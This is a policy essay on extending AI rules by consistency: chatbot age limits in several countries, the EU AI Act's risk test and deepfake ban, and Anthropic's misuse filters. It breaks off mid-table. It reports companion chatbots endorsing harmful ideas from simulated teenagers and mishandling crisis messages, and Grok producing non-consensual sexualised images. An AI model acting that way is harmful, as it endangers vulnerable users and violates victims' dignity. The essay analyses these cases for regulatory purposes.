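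If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where a human is available. Operators would also have to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, or manipulates users into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from other people. Any chatbot likely to provide pornography would need age checks for that content.

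DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says the crisis rule is almost certainly a direct response to the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, earlier that year. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months before the shooting without telling the police. If the law firm is right, this part of the bill came from a scandal and would exist even without the social media limit. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that, as of 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year.

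The bill New Zealand's government introduced on 24 August 2026 is the clearest case of an age limit moving from social media to chatbots. JURIST's *New Zealand PM introduces under-16 social media and AI companion ban* reports that the bill would require both social media platforms and AI companions to verify users' ages and keep out under-16s, but would exempt messaging. Companies that broke the social media limit could face penalties of up to NZ$40 million or 10% of global turnover, according to Simpson Grierson's *Logged out*.

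Two of the three parties in the governing coalition opposed the bill from the start. PBS's *New Zealand's prime minister proposes banning children from using social media* reports that there was no time for a vote before Parliament dissolved on 1 October for the November election. Under New Zealand's rules, unfinished bills lapse unless the new Parliament reinstates them.

### The reasons for including chatbots

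Some arguments for covering chatbots are based on how dangerous they are. In eSafety's announcement about the four companion services, Inman Grant said that AI companions were "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds". This could support an a fortiori argument only if companions are more dangerous than social media, which she didn't claim. Britain's choice of a minimum age of 18 for romantic companions and 16 for social media suggests that its government thinks romantic companions are more dangerous, but 18 is also the age at which British law lets people watch pornography.

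A comment in Reuters' *Canada introduces legislation to ban social media for children under 16* (2026) grouped AI chatbots with social media: "Social media platforms and AI chatbots are designed to capture attention." This argument from similarity is weak, because television and novels are designed to capture attention too.

Another argument is that children who lose social media will move to chatbots. The British Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's fact sheet *New rules to protect children online* (2026) raises the question of what children will do with the time they now spend on social media. They could plausibly spend it talking to chatbots.

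By this argument, a limit on companions might be worth having even if they are safer than social media. Suppose a ban takes 100 hours a year of social media away from a child, who spends 40 of those hours with a companion instead. If an hour with a companion does half as much harm as an hour on social media, the switch cancels a fifth of the ban's benefit. The argument depends on how many children switch, which governments could measure in Australia before copying its limit.

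The British government has also talked about closing loopholes, promising in February 2026 that "no platform gets a free pass". Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act covered search services and services where users share content, but standalone chatbots didn't clearly fit into either group. The government therefore planned to give chatbot providers the same duties regarding illegal content.

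This is consistency pressure without any claim that the uncovered case is riskier. This reasoning works well for illegal content, because an image of child abuse is just as illegal when a chatbot makes it as when a user posts it, but less well for an age limit on accounts. eSafety's overview says the Australian limit is meant to protect children from the risks of being logged in, especially design features that encourage them to stay longer and may expose them to harmful content. A chatbot may also encourage a child to keep talking, but it has no feed of other users' posts and doesn't put the child in touch with strangers.

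New Zealand's education minister, Erica Stanford, made a different consistency argument. According to Bell Gully's *Online safety legislation arrives in New Zealand*, she said the bill "brings New Zealand into line with other countries" that were making technology companies more responsible for children's safety. Senator Schultz predicted similar pressure in Wisconsin, where a rule in Milwaukee would make other towns ask why they were different. But Australia, which started the trend, hadn't applied its under-16 limit to companions, so New Zealand was going further on this point.

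### Are companions riskier than social media?

Much of the research on children and companion chatbots tests what they say. In a 2025 study, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as troubled teenagers and talked to ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. He proposed six bad ideas to each one, such as staying in a bedroom for a month without seeing anyone. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals.

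The same year, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots with messages from simulated teenagers in emergencies, including suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. Companion chatbots responded appropriately about 22% of the time, compared with about 83% for general assistants. This gap is a good reason to treat the two kinds of chatbot differently, but neither study shows what happens to real teenagers after they read such answers.

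Surveys cover real teenagers, though they rely on self-reports. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that wants companies to keep under-18s off AI companions, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had tried a companion. About a third of those users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, while 39% said they had practised social skills with one and then used them in real life.

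eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 found that only 8% had used a companion, or an estimated 200,000 children nationwide. American teenagers are probably not nine times as keen on companions as Australian children. Most of the gap presumably comes from the younger sample and from how each survey defined a companion.

Some young people also say that chatbots help them. In 2025, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those users found it at least somewhat helpful. These ratings don't prove that the advice was good, since users might also like a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

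A randomised trial would be better evidence. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran one in 2025 with 981 people, who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it most were lonelier at the end. But the participants were adults, every group used the chatbot, and lonely people may have used it more.

Researchers have studied social media for much longer, but they still disagree about its effects. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Luca Braghieri and colleagues provided better evidence of cause and effect in 2022 by comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different times. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Those students were mostly adults using a website without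 today's video feeds. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

Nobody can say with much confidence that AI companions do more harm than social media on average. Even if each hour of use is worse, the total harm could well be smaller for now if only 8% of children use companions. The evidence is better for particular dangers. Offering sexual roleplay to children or ignoring a suicidal message is bad enough that a regulator can act without comparing companions with Instagram.

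This makes the Australian codes and the British limit on romantic companions look like principled extensions of the rules on pornography, because both apply an accepted age limit to similar material in a new form. New Zealand's limit would also keep a 15-year-old from using a companion that never discusses sex, and the evidence for that is much thinner. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, introduced the bill with a figure on social media use, which is not evidence about companions. He said that one in three children aged 13 to 17 spent at least five hours a day on social media, according to the National Party's *Government moves to ban U16s from social media* (2026).

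An age limit on all chatbots would be even harder to justify. In eSafety's survey, 79% of children had used a companion or an assistant, about ten times the share who had used a companion, and many use assistants for homework. Inman Grant also warned that companions and assistants were becoming harder to tell apart, which will make a limit based on the type of product harder to apply. Britain's plan to restrict intimate functions on every chatbot avoids some of this difficulty, because it would still apply if a homework assistant gained those functions.

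### Transplanted rules and purpose-built ones

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help to fund, thinks legislators are reusing a plan that has already failed. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots in the United States. She argues that many of them copy age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media rules. In her view, these measures cut children off from a technology's benefits without addressing its particular risks, and they also inconvenience adults.

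Ambrose accepts that child suicides and violent shootings show a need for chatbot rules, but she rejects the a fortiori argument's hidden premise that the social media remedies would work. She prefers parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and standards for chatbots that give professional advice. She also wants phones and computers to have an optional "child flag" that a parent would switch on once. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content.

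The flag would barely inconvenience adults, but it would protect only children whose parents use it. Self-regulation, which she also favours, has a poor record. eSafety found that 80% of Australian children aged 8 to 12 used social media, although most platforms had a minimum age of 13. Nomi and Chub AI told eSafety they had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, responded to this sort of proposal by saying that companies had had "countless opportunities to keep children safe".

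Child health groups take a position somewhere in between. The Paediatric Society of New Zealand strongly supports that country's bill but says an age restriction in isolation "is not the solution" (*PSNZ Welcomes Online Safety Bill, But Says Restrictions Alone Won't Protect Tamariki*, 2026; "tamariki" is Māori for children). Netsafe (2026), an online safety organisation, also welcomed the bill but warned against rushing it.

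California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, shows what a purpose-built rule can look like. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts customer service bots and most video game characters. It sets no minimum age. The law requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
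- have a procedure for suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law that requires suicide procedures and regular reminders for users of all ages.

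These duties address things that chatbots do and social media feeds mostly don't, such as claiming to be human. They also make the product safer for a lonely 19-year-old, whom an age limit wouldn't help. But the protections for children cover only users whom operators "know to be minors". An operator that never asks about age may not know, so these protections work best where somebody checks ages. A reminder every three hours is also a mild remedy, because a child will already have been talking for three hours when the first one appears.

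On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it might amount to a total ban. California legislators therefore had both models to consider, and the purpose-built one became law.

The Australian codes combine the two approaches fairly well. A lower-risk service can either check ages or prevent the harmful material, so a company with a safe chatbot doesn't have to ask anyone for identification. Canada plans a similar choice for social media. Its regulator could exempt a platform with adequate safeguards from the minimum age.

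### Age checks spread

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that age checks spread once companies have built them. Volokh used street cameras to illustrate this kind of slippery slope, in which the first rule makes the next one cheaper to implement.

Recent events fit the prediction. Britain required age checks for online pornography from July 2025 and is now adding social media and romantic AI companions. According to its fact sheet, adults who have already verified their age under the existing law wouldn't need to do so again, so the second rule will inconvenience them less than the first did. Australia introduced checks for social media in December 2025, for logged-in users of search engines in June 2026 and for downloads of adult apps in September 2026. The Australian sequence is weaker evidence than it looks, because eSafety had asked for the search engine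 and app store codes before the social media limit existed.

Canada's treatment of video games may be a better example of consistency pressure. Collins (2026), in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*, reports that the minister, Marc Miller, deliberately left games out of the bill when he introduced it in June. He said they weren't expressly social media and that covering them would intrude on private messages. By December he was considering adding them. Children can meet strangers in a game much as they can on social media, so the omission was bound to look odd, but his worry about private messages remains.

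Governments mostly answer such criticism by saying the checks are less intrusive than people fear. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says the Australian codes don't require government ID or require user information to be shared with the government. The British fact sheet says many adults could pass the checks because they have had an account for more than 16 years or have linked a credit card to it. Smalley reports that Britain's privacy regulator reviewed 14 providers of age checks and concluded that the checks could work without threatening privacy.

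These are good answers to the complaint about privacy, if they hold up in practice. They don't answer the complaint about spread, and may strengthen it, because a cheap and private check is easier to require elsewhere. Wider use isn't bad in itself. If checks burden adults very little, more uses will be justified, and each can be judged on how well it protects children.

Canada's bill would start the social media age limit first and let the regulator exempt safe platforms later, but the regulator doesn't exist yet. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, cites a Conservative MP who said that, by the government's estimates, appointing the regulator and issuing rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. Millions of Canadians might therefore have to prove their age to platforms that are later exempted. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the committee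 to delay the limit until the regulator can review platforms' safety plans.

The bill does require a minister to review the age limit within three years, but another MP complained that it has no expiry date. The European Union's menthol exemption showed that this difference matters. A minister can review the limit and leave it unchanged, whereas an expiry date would force Parliament to vote again if it wanted to keep the limit.

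## The EU AI Act's equal-or-greater-risk test

In most of the cases so far, an inconsistency in the rules became an issue only when somebody complained. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a procedure for finding inconsistencies. Once a year the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, must check whether the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk AI need to change. It can add a use to the high-risk list without new legislation, but only if that use is at least as risky as those already listed.

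The test comes close to writing the a fortiori argument into law, but the Commission has added nothing to the high-risk list so far. The prohibited list has no such test, and it grew in 2026, when legislators banned AI systems that make sexual imagery of people without their consent.

### The two lists

Article 5 of the Act prohibits a few practices that the EU considers incompatible with its values. For example, companies may not sell AI that seriously harms people by manipulating them or exploiting their vulnerabilities. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

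High-risk systems are legal, but their developers have to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and cybersecurity, among other things. Some of these systems are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, or safety components of products such as lifts and toys. The others appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

| Area | Example of a listed use |
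|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping the electricity supply safe |
| Education | Grading students' work |
| Employment | Screening CVs |
| Essential services | Pricing life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Assessing who is at risk of becoming a crime victim |
| Migration and border control | Examining asylum applications |
| Justice and elections | Influencing how people vote |

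Under certain conditions, a developer whose system has a listed use can still avoid the requirements by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these developers no longer have to register such systems in an EU database. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this proposal and kept a simpler form of registration.

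### "Equivalent to, or greater than"

Under *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may add a use to Annex III only if the system is intended for one of the eight areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that is "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from systems already on the list.

Article 7 gives eleven criteria for assessing the risk. The Commission has to consider, among other things:

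- how widely people use the system or are likely to;
- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern;
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect;
- whether those people can opt out, and whether they are vulnerable;
- how easily someone could reverse the outcome (harm to health, safety or rights never counts as easily reversible);
- how much good the system does;
- how well existing EU law already prevents or remedies the harm.

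The last two criteria improve on comparing risks alone. If a system does a lot of good, a rule that discourages its use has a larger downside, and if another law already prevents most of the harm, a new rule has less left to prevent. But none of the criteria covers whether the high-risk requirements would work for the new use, which an a fortiori argument tacitly assumes. The Commission could still consider whether they would work, because Article 7 allows it to add a use but doesn't oblige it to. Parliament or the Council can also block an addition by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

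Article 7 doesn't specify which listed use is the benchmark. Suppose three listed uses carry risks of 40, 60 and 90 units, and a new use carries 45. The new use meets the test if the Commission compares it with the least risky listed use, but not with the average of about 63.

Using the least risky listed use as the benchmark would also let mistakes accumulate, because a mistaken addition can lower the benchmark but never raise it. If the Commission overestimated the risk of a use that poses 30 units of risk and listed it, every later candidate would need only 30 units to qualify.

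Under a separate test, the Commission can remove a listed use only if it finds that the use "no longer poses any significant risks" and that removing it wouldn't reduce the overall level of protection. This test doesn't compare the use with others. If a listed use turned out to be safer than an unlisted one, that might be a reason to add the unlisted use, but it wouldn't be enough to remove the listed one. Article 7 therefore lets the Commission respond to an inconsistency by extending the rules but not by relaxing them, although legislators can still relax them.

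### The first annual review

The first review was due in August 2025, but the European Commission missed that deadline (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*) and finished in May 2026. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on discussions with member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

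Member states mostly thought it was too early to change either list. The consultation, in June and July 2025, received 547 responses. Around 20% suggested additions to the high-risk list and slightly more than 10% suggested new prohibitions. The Commission interpreted this as substantial support for the existing lists, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. Companies were also the largest group of respondents, with 150 responses compared with 56 from civil society organisations, and those that sell AI have an obvious reason not to ask for more rules.

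The incidents came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It recorded 3,791 between January 2024 and May 2025, mainly from news reports. The Commission sorted them as follows:

1. It set aside almost half because the AI Act didn't apply or other EU law already covered the problem. Many of these were copyright disputes.
2. It set aside another 10% or so because they involved products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which this review didn't cover.
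3. It set aside incidents that the Act's transparency rules should address, such as unmarked deepfakes, and incidents that were only hypothetical.
4. It examined the remaining 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, more closely. About two thirds of these involved practices that were prohibited or might deserve to be. The other third, fewer than 400 incidents, fell in the high-risk areas.

This is a reasonable way to find problems that journalists notice, but it is bad at finding less visible ones. A person whose CV is rejected by software may never learn that software was involved, so the case is unlikely to reach a newspaper. The European Commission acknowledged that the database was incomplete, that many incidents happened outside Europe, and that the summaries were often too short to classify properly.

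It recommended no additions to the high-risk list. Its best reason was that the high-risk requirements hadn't yet begun to apply. Nobody knew how well they would work for CV screening, so it was hard to predict how well they would work for similar uses.

Some respondents simply appealed to consistency. They asked why the list covers AI used for life and health insurance but not for car, home or disability insurance, and they asked similar questions about tenant screening and debt collection. The Commission left many of these questions to future guidelines and promised to collect evidence on the rest.

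### Learning tools, gun licences and traffic cameras

The review considered, for example, AI that personalises lessons for people who are teaching themselves. Education is a listed area, so these tools could meet the first condition. But the Commission concluded that in most cases they were less risky than the listed uses. It had found little evidence of serious harm and no incidents.

That seems right, even though the incident data is weak. An adult who dislikes a language app can delete it, but a student usually can't opt out of the system that grades her exam. Article 7's criterion about opting out is a good reason to treat the two differently.

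A member state also proposed covering AI that public authorities use to decide who gets a driving licence, a firearms licence or a permit to work with explosives. The Commission replied that there was "scant evidence" for classing these uses as high-risk and that it would keep watching them.

This answer is less convincing. A tool that wrongly approves a gun licence could contribute to a murder, and Article 7 requires the Commission to consider potential harm as well as past harm. If few authorities use such tools yet, the absence of incidents is unsurprising. But limited use also means little total harm for now, and an official may check the tool's recommendation.

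The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act two months later, gave slightly more weight to the danger. According to its explanatory recitals, bias in tools for assessing permit and licence applications can restrict people's rights. The regulation made it easier to check these tools for bias but didn't add them to the high-risk list.

The clearest example of this comparison involves AI cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowd density, which featured in several incidents. The Commission accepted that the cameras belonged to law enforcement, a listed area, and compared them with the law enforcement uses already on the list. It found them less risky because most traffic offences have milder consequences than crimes, and because crowd monitoring is for safety and has no direct effect on fundamental rights. A protester might dispute the claim about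 crowd monitoring, but the Commission gave a proper answer to a consistency argument, since it identified a difference between the cases and explained why it mattered.

### Therapy chatbots

Self-help chatbots offer emotional support in conversation but usually aren't sold as medical devices. One member state asked whether they should be high-risk, and many people in the consultation raised the same worry about them and about AI companions. The Commission answered that existing rules already covered several kinds:

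- A chatbot that a company markets for treating a specific mental health condition is probably a medical device, and has to meet strict requirements.
- Article 5 may prohibit a chatbot that harms its users by manipulating them or exploiting their vulnerabilities.
- A chatbot with emotion recognition may be high-risk under the biometrics heading.
- Chatbots generally have to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI.

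These rules leave a large gap. A company can often avoid the medical rules by promising to support users' wellbeing instead of treating their depression, even if the conversations are much the same. Canada's chatbot bill is meant to avoid this problem by covering systems according to what they can do. The biometrics heading is a poor fit too, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. A chatbot that infers sadness from somebody's voice could be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages probably isn't.

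The Commission accepted that most of the remaining chatbots fit no listed use. Article 7 exists to add unlisted uses, so that alone doesn't exclude them. The bigger obstacle is that a new use must fall in a listed area, and none of the eight is health or emotional support. "Essential services" includes health insurance and emergency calls, but it would be a stretch to call a wellbeing app an essential service.

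So the Commission may never compare the risks. Companion chatbots did badly in the tests with simulated teenage emergencies, and a bad answer to a suicidal user could do far more harm than a CV scanner that wrongly rejects a job applicant. This doesn't prove that therapy chatbots are riskier overall, especially as many young people say that chatbots have helped them. Even with proof, the Commission couldn't add therapy chatbots to the high-risk list unless they fit one of its existing areas.

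The Commission doesn't have to review the areas themselves until 2 August 2028. Adding an area would probably take new legislation, because Article 7 lets the Commission change only the uses within existing areas. Until then, a use that is riskier than a listed one can stay outside the high-risk class simply because of its subject. The Commission says it will monitor these chatbots closely, while several other countries are already setting age limits on similar products.

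A decent argument for fixing the areas in advance is that it makes scope creep less likely. In the battery example, people who wanted to test only e-bikes had reason to fear that a later legislature would add scooters. But a government that supported the AI Act because it covered eight areas can be fairly confident that officials won't add a ninth on their own. The drawback is that some dangerous products are left out for longer, though the delay would be shorter if the Commission also had to review the areas every year.

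### How sexual deepfakes joined the prohibited list

The Commission can't add to the prohibited list by itself, and Article 5 contains no test for additions. The Commission therefore worked out its own criteria from the purpose of the Act. It looks for practices that undermine EU values or rights and that the list doesn't cover, then asks whether other EU laws leave a gap. When a member state suggested banning AI that creates malware, for instance, the Commission thought other laws probably covered the risk.

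Sexual deepfakes passed both parts of the test. The existing prohibitions apply to AI that manipulates or exploits people into harmful behaviour. A deepfake app doesn't do this to the woman whose photograph somebody uploads, and she may not even know about it.

The problem was already visible in the incidents from 2024 and early 2025, and several people raised it in the consultation that summer. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, didn't include a ban. It was mainly meant to make the Act easier to comply with.

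Around the start of 2026, users of the social media platform X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that Grok had published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Associated Press (2026) reported that some images appeared to include children and that some governments had banned the service.

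On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Officials wanted to know whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Act could address how X handled the images, but it didn't stop a company from selling a separate app to make them.

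Legislators used the Omnibus to close the gap. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dates the main steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The Council adopts its negotiating position |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its own |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it |

Inside Privacy notes that both positions limited the ban to systems without adequate safeguards, but only the Council's covered child abuse material. MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reports that governments also wanted a late exemption to let police generate fake abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks. The May deal covered both adults and children, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains, and gave companies until 2 December to comply.

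Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The vote was on the whole package, so it is weak evidence of how many members had doubts about the ban. The regulation became law in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

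Consistency pressure probably wasn't the main cause of the ban. The regulation's recitals justify it by the harm to victims, not by comparison with other prohibited practices, though someone could have argued that it was absurd to forbid an employer to read workers' emotions while allowing an app that makes fake nude images of them. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* says the ban came in the wake of the Grok scandal. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it "something that our citizens expect".

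People would have wanted action against Grok even if the AI Act had never prohibited anything. Acting was easier because legislators already had a list of prohibitions, a system of fines and an amending bill they hoped to finish by August. The case resembles Volokh's example of street cameras more than his example of voters who dislike unequal treatment.

The annual review played at most a small part in the ban. Bertuzzi reports that the Commission had told a member of Parliament by March that existing prohibitions didn't cover sexual deepfakes. But the Commission published the review on 20 May, almost two weeks after negotiators agreed to the ban.

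### What the ban leaves out

A ban on every AI system that could produce a sexual deepfake would cover many ordinary image generators, so the European Union narrowed its ban in several ways.

The rule on adults applies only to realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so the ban covers a realistic nude set on the moon but not a cartoon. It also excludes edits that don't make an existing intimate picture more revealing, such as changing its background.

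An image is legal if the person shown consented freely and explicitly to that particular use. Developers of systems meant to create intimate images therefore need a reliable way to collect and prove consent. The rule on child abuse material has no consent exception, but it allows some lawful activities, such as police investigations and testing whether a system's safeguards work.

The most important limit concerns safeguards. A developer breaks the ban if its system is intended to make the forbidden material. A developer of a general image generator breaks it only if both of these are true:

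- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes to the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The safeguards could include removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its outputs. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. It is unclear how much reduction is sufficient. If users make a million attempts and a filter blocks 99% of them, 10,000 still succeed.

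The rule for users is narrower, applying only to "deployers" who use AI for the purpose of making the material, so accidental output doesn't count. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph for fun is therefore probably not covered, and any punishment would have to come from criminal law. This makes some sense, because the AI Act mostly regulates products, and supervising a few developers is easier than finding every user.

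The ban probably doesn't cover all of the images that prompted it. The Associated Press described Grok putting women in transparent bikinis or revealing clothing. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so the ban might cover a picture of a woman in a transparent bikini but wouldn't cover one in an ordinary bikini. A woman might find a fake picture of herself in an ordinary bikini humiliating too, but a rule against revealing clothing would be much vaguer and could cover apps for trying on swimwear.

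This looks like a principled extension. The AI Act prohibits practices that are especially abusive and violate people's dignity, and making fake sexual images of someone without consent fits that justification well. The condition about safeguards also limits the burden on developers, who can go on selling general image tools. It is too early to know whether the rule works, because it has applied for only a few days. The Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies have to obey the ban before they know exactly how officials will interpret it.

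### Trimming and delaying the high-risk rules

The 2026 regulation added to the prohibited list but cut back the high-risk class. AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift. According to the recitals, the definition of a safety component was unclear and risked extending the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". This is close to scope creep, and legislators acted before the rule had started to apply.

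The amendment kept the old wording and added a definition of a safety function. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that merely assists users, saves time or improves performance isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

In a lift, for example, software that detects a person standing in the doorway would be a safety component, while software that dispatches cars to reduce waiting times normally would not. But the dispatch software would also count as a safety component if a fault in it could make a car move with its doors open. This exception is important because the purpose a developer chooses for its software doesn't determine what happens when the software fails.

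Legislators based this change on the purpose of the high-risk rules, which is to protect people from serious harm, and excluded components to which that purpose doesn't apply. Nobody had to argue that another product faced weaker rules, so the change differs from relaxing rules for the sake of consistency. Article 7's removal test would not have applied here, because it covers only the uses in Annex III.

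The regulation also postponed the high-risk requirements, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing how. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's other lead negotiator, told businesses that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

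Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and criticises the changes as "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU mostly gave itself more time. That is a fair description of the delay, which leaves most of the requirements unchanged. It is a bit harsh on the new definition of a safety component, which could permanently exempt some developers from requirements that would have done little for safety.

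The delay also affects future extensions. Article 7 now applies only from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the Commission probably can't add a use to Annex III before then. It will also have to wait longer for evidence on whether the requirements work. By August 2028, when it has to review the eight areas, the rules for Annex III uses will have applied for only eight months.

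Under the new dates, old and new systems also face different rules, much as old and new pesticides did under the Delaney Clause. The requirements don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If one company starts selling a CV scanner to private employers in November 2027 and a competitor launches an equally risky one in January 2028, only the competitor has to meet the requirements.

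## AI developers' misuse filters, from bioweapons to AI research

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned on filters meant to stop a new model from helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. By June 2026, the filters on its best public model also covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and some kinds of AI research.

A misuse filter is a classifier that checks requests to an AI model, or its answers, and blocks or reroutes those on restricted subjects. It is usually a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main one. Anthropic writes the rules for its filters, so it can extend or relax them within days, whereas the FDA took 35 years to extend its ban on Red No. 3 from cosmetics to food.

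### From weapons to hacking

Claude Opus 4 was the first model with these filters. Anthropic added them as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model fell short of the company's danger threshold. The filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mainly targeted long, step-by-step help that people couldn't get without a language model. They weren't meant to block single facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though Anthropic conceded that they sometimes might. Anthropic also gave some users access to models without these filters.

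This first rule had a fairly narrow justification. Anthropic accepted some inconvenience to harmless users because an answer might give somebody substantial extra help with killing a very large number of people.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a separate nuclear filter that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that the physics behind reactors can also help people build bombs, which was the same reason behind the first rule. The filter barely extended the May rules, which already covered nuclear weapons on paper, but government experts could tell Anthropic which conversations to worry about.

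The same month, Anthropic rewrote its usage policy, the rules that customers agree to follow. The old policy had a general ban on using Claude to make weapons. According to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, the new one specifically named high-yield explosives and the four kinds of weapon that the May filters covered. It also gained a section on cyberattacks. Anthropic explained in *Usage policy update* (2025) that AI systems were getting much better at carrying out tasks by themselves, which could help people create malware and commit abuse on a large scale.

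That reason was partly new. Hacking rarely kills anyone, but it is much more common than bioterrorism, and Anthropic had already published a report on malicious uses of Claude. Anthropic would have needed a rule against malware even if nobody had worried about bioweapons, so consistency pressure isn't necessary to explain this step.

The update also relaxed a rule. Anthropic had banned all lobbying and campaign content because it didn't know how AI-written material would affect elections. Users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research and civic education, so the company limited it to content that deceives people, disrupts democratic processes or targets particular voters. Anthropic extended one restriction and narrowed another on the same day, so its rules don't seem to be only getting stricter.

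### What Claude Fable 5 blocked

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so the company limited access to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions: Claude Fable 5, which had filters and was open to anyone, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted for vetted partners.

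When a filter on Fable 5 detected a restricted subject, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. (For developers who connected their own software to Fable 5, the default was to block the request and return a reason.) Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The filters covered four subjects, and the justification changed from one to the next:

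| Subject | Anthropic's stated reason | Compared with the 2025 weapons filters |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Blocking only obvious weapons questions might no longer stop a capable group | The same reason, with far wider coverage |
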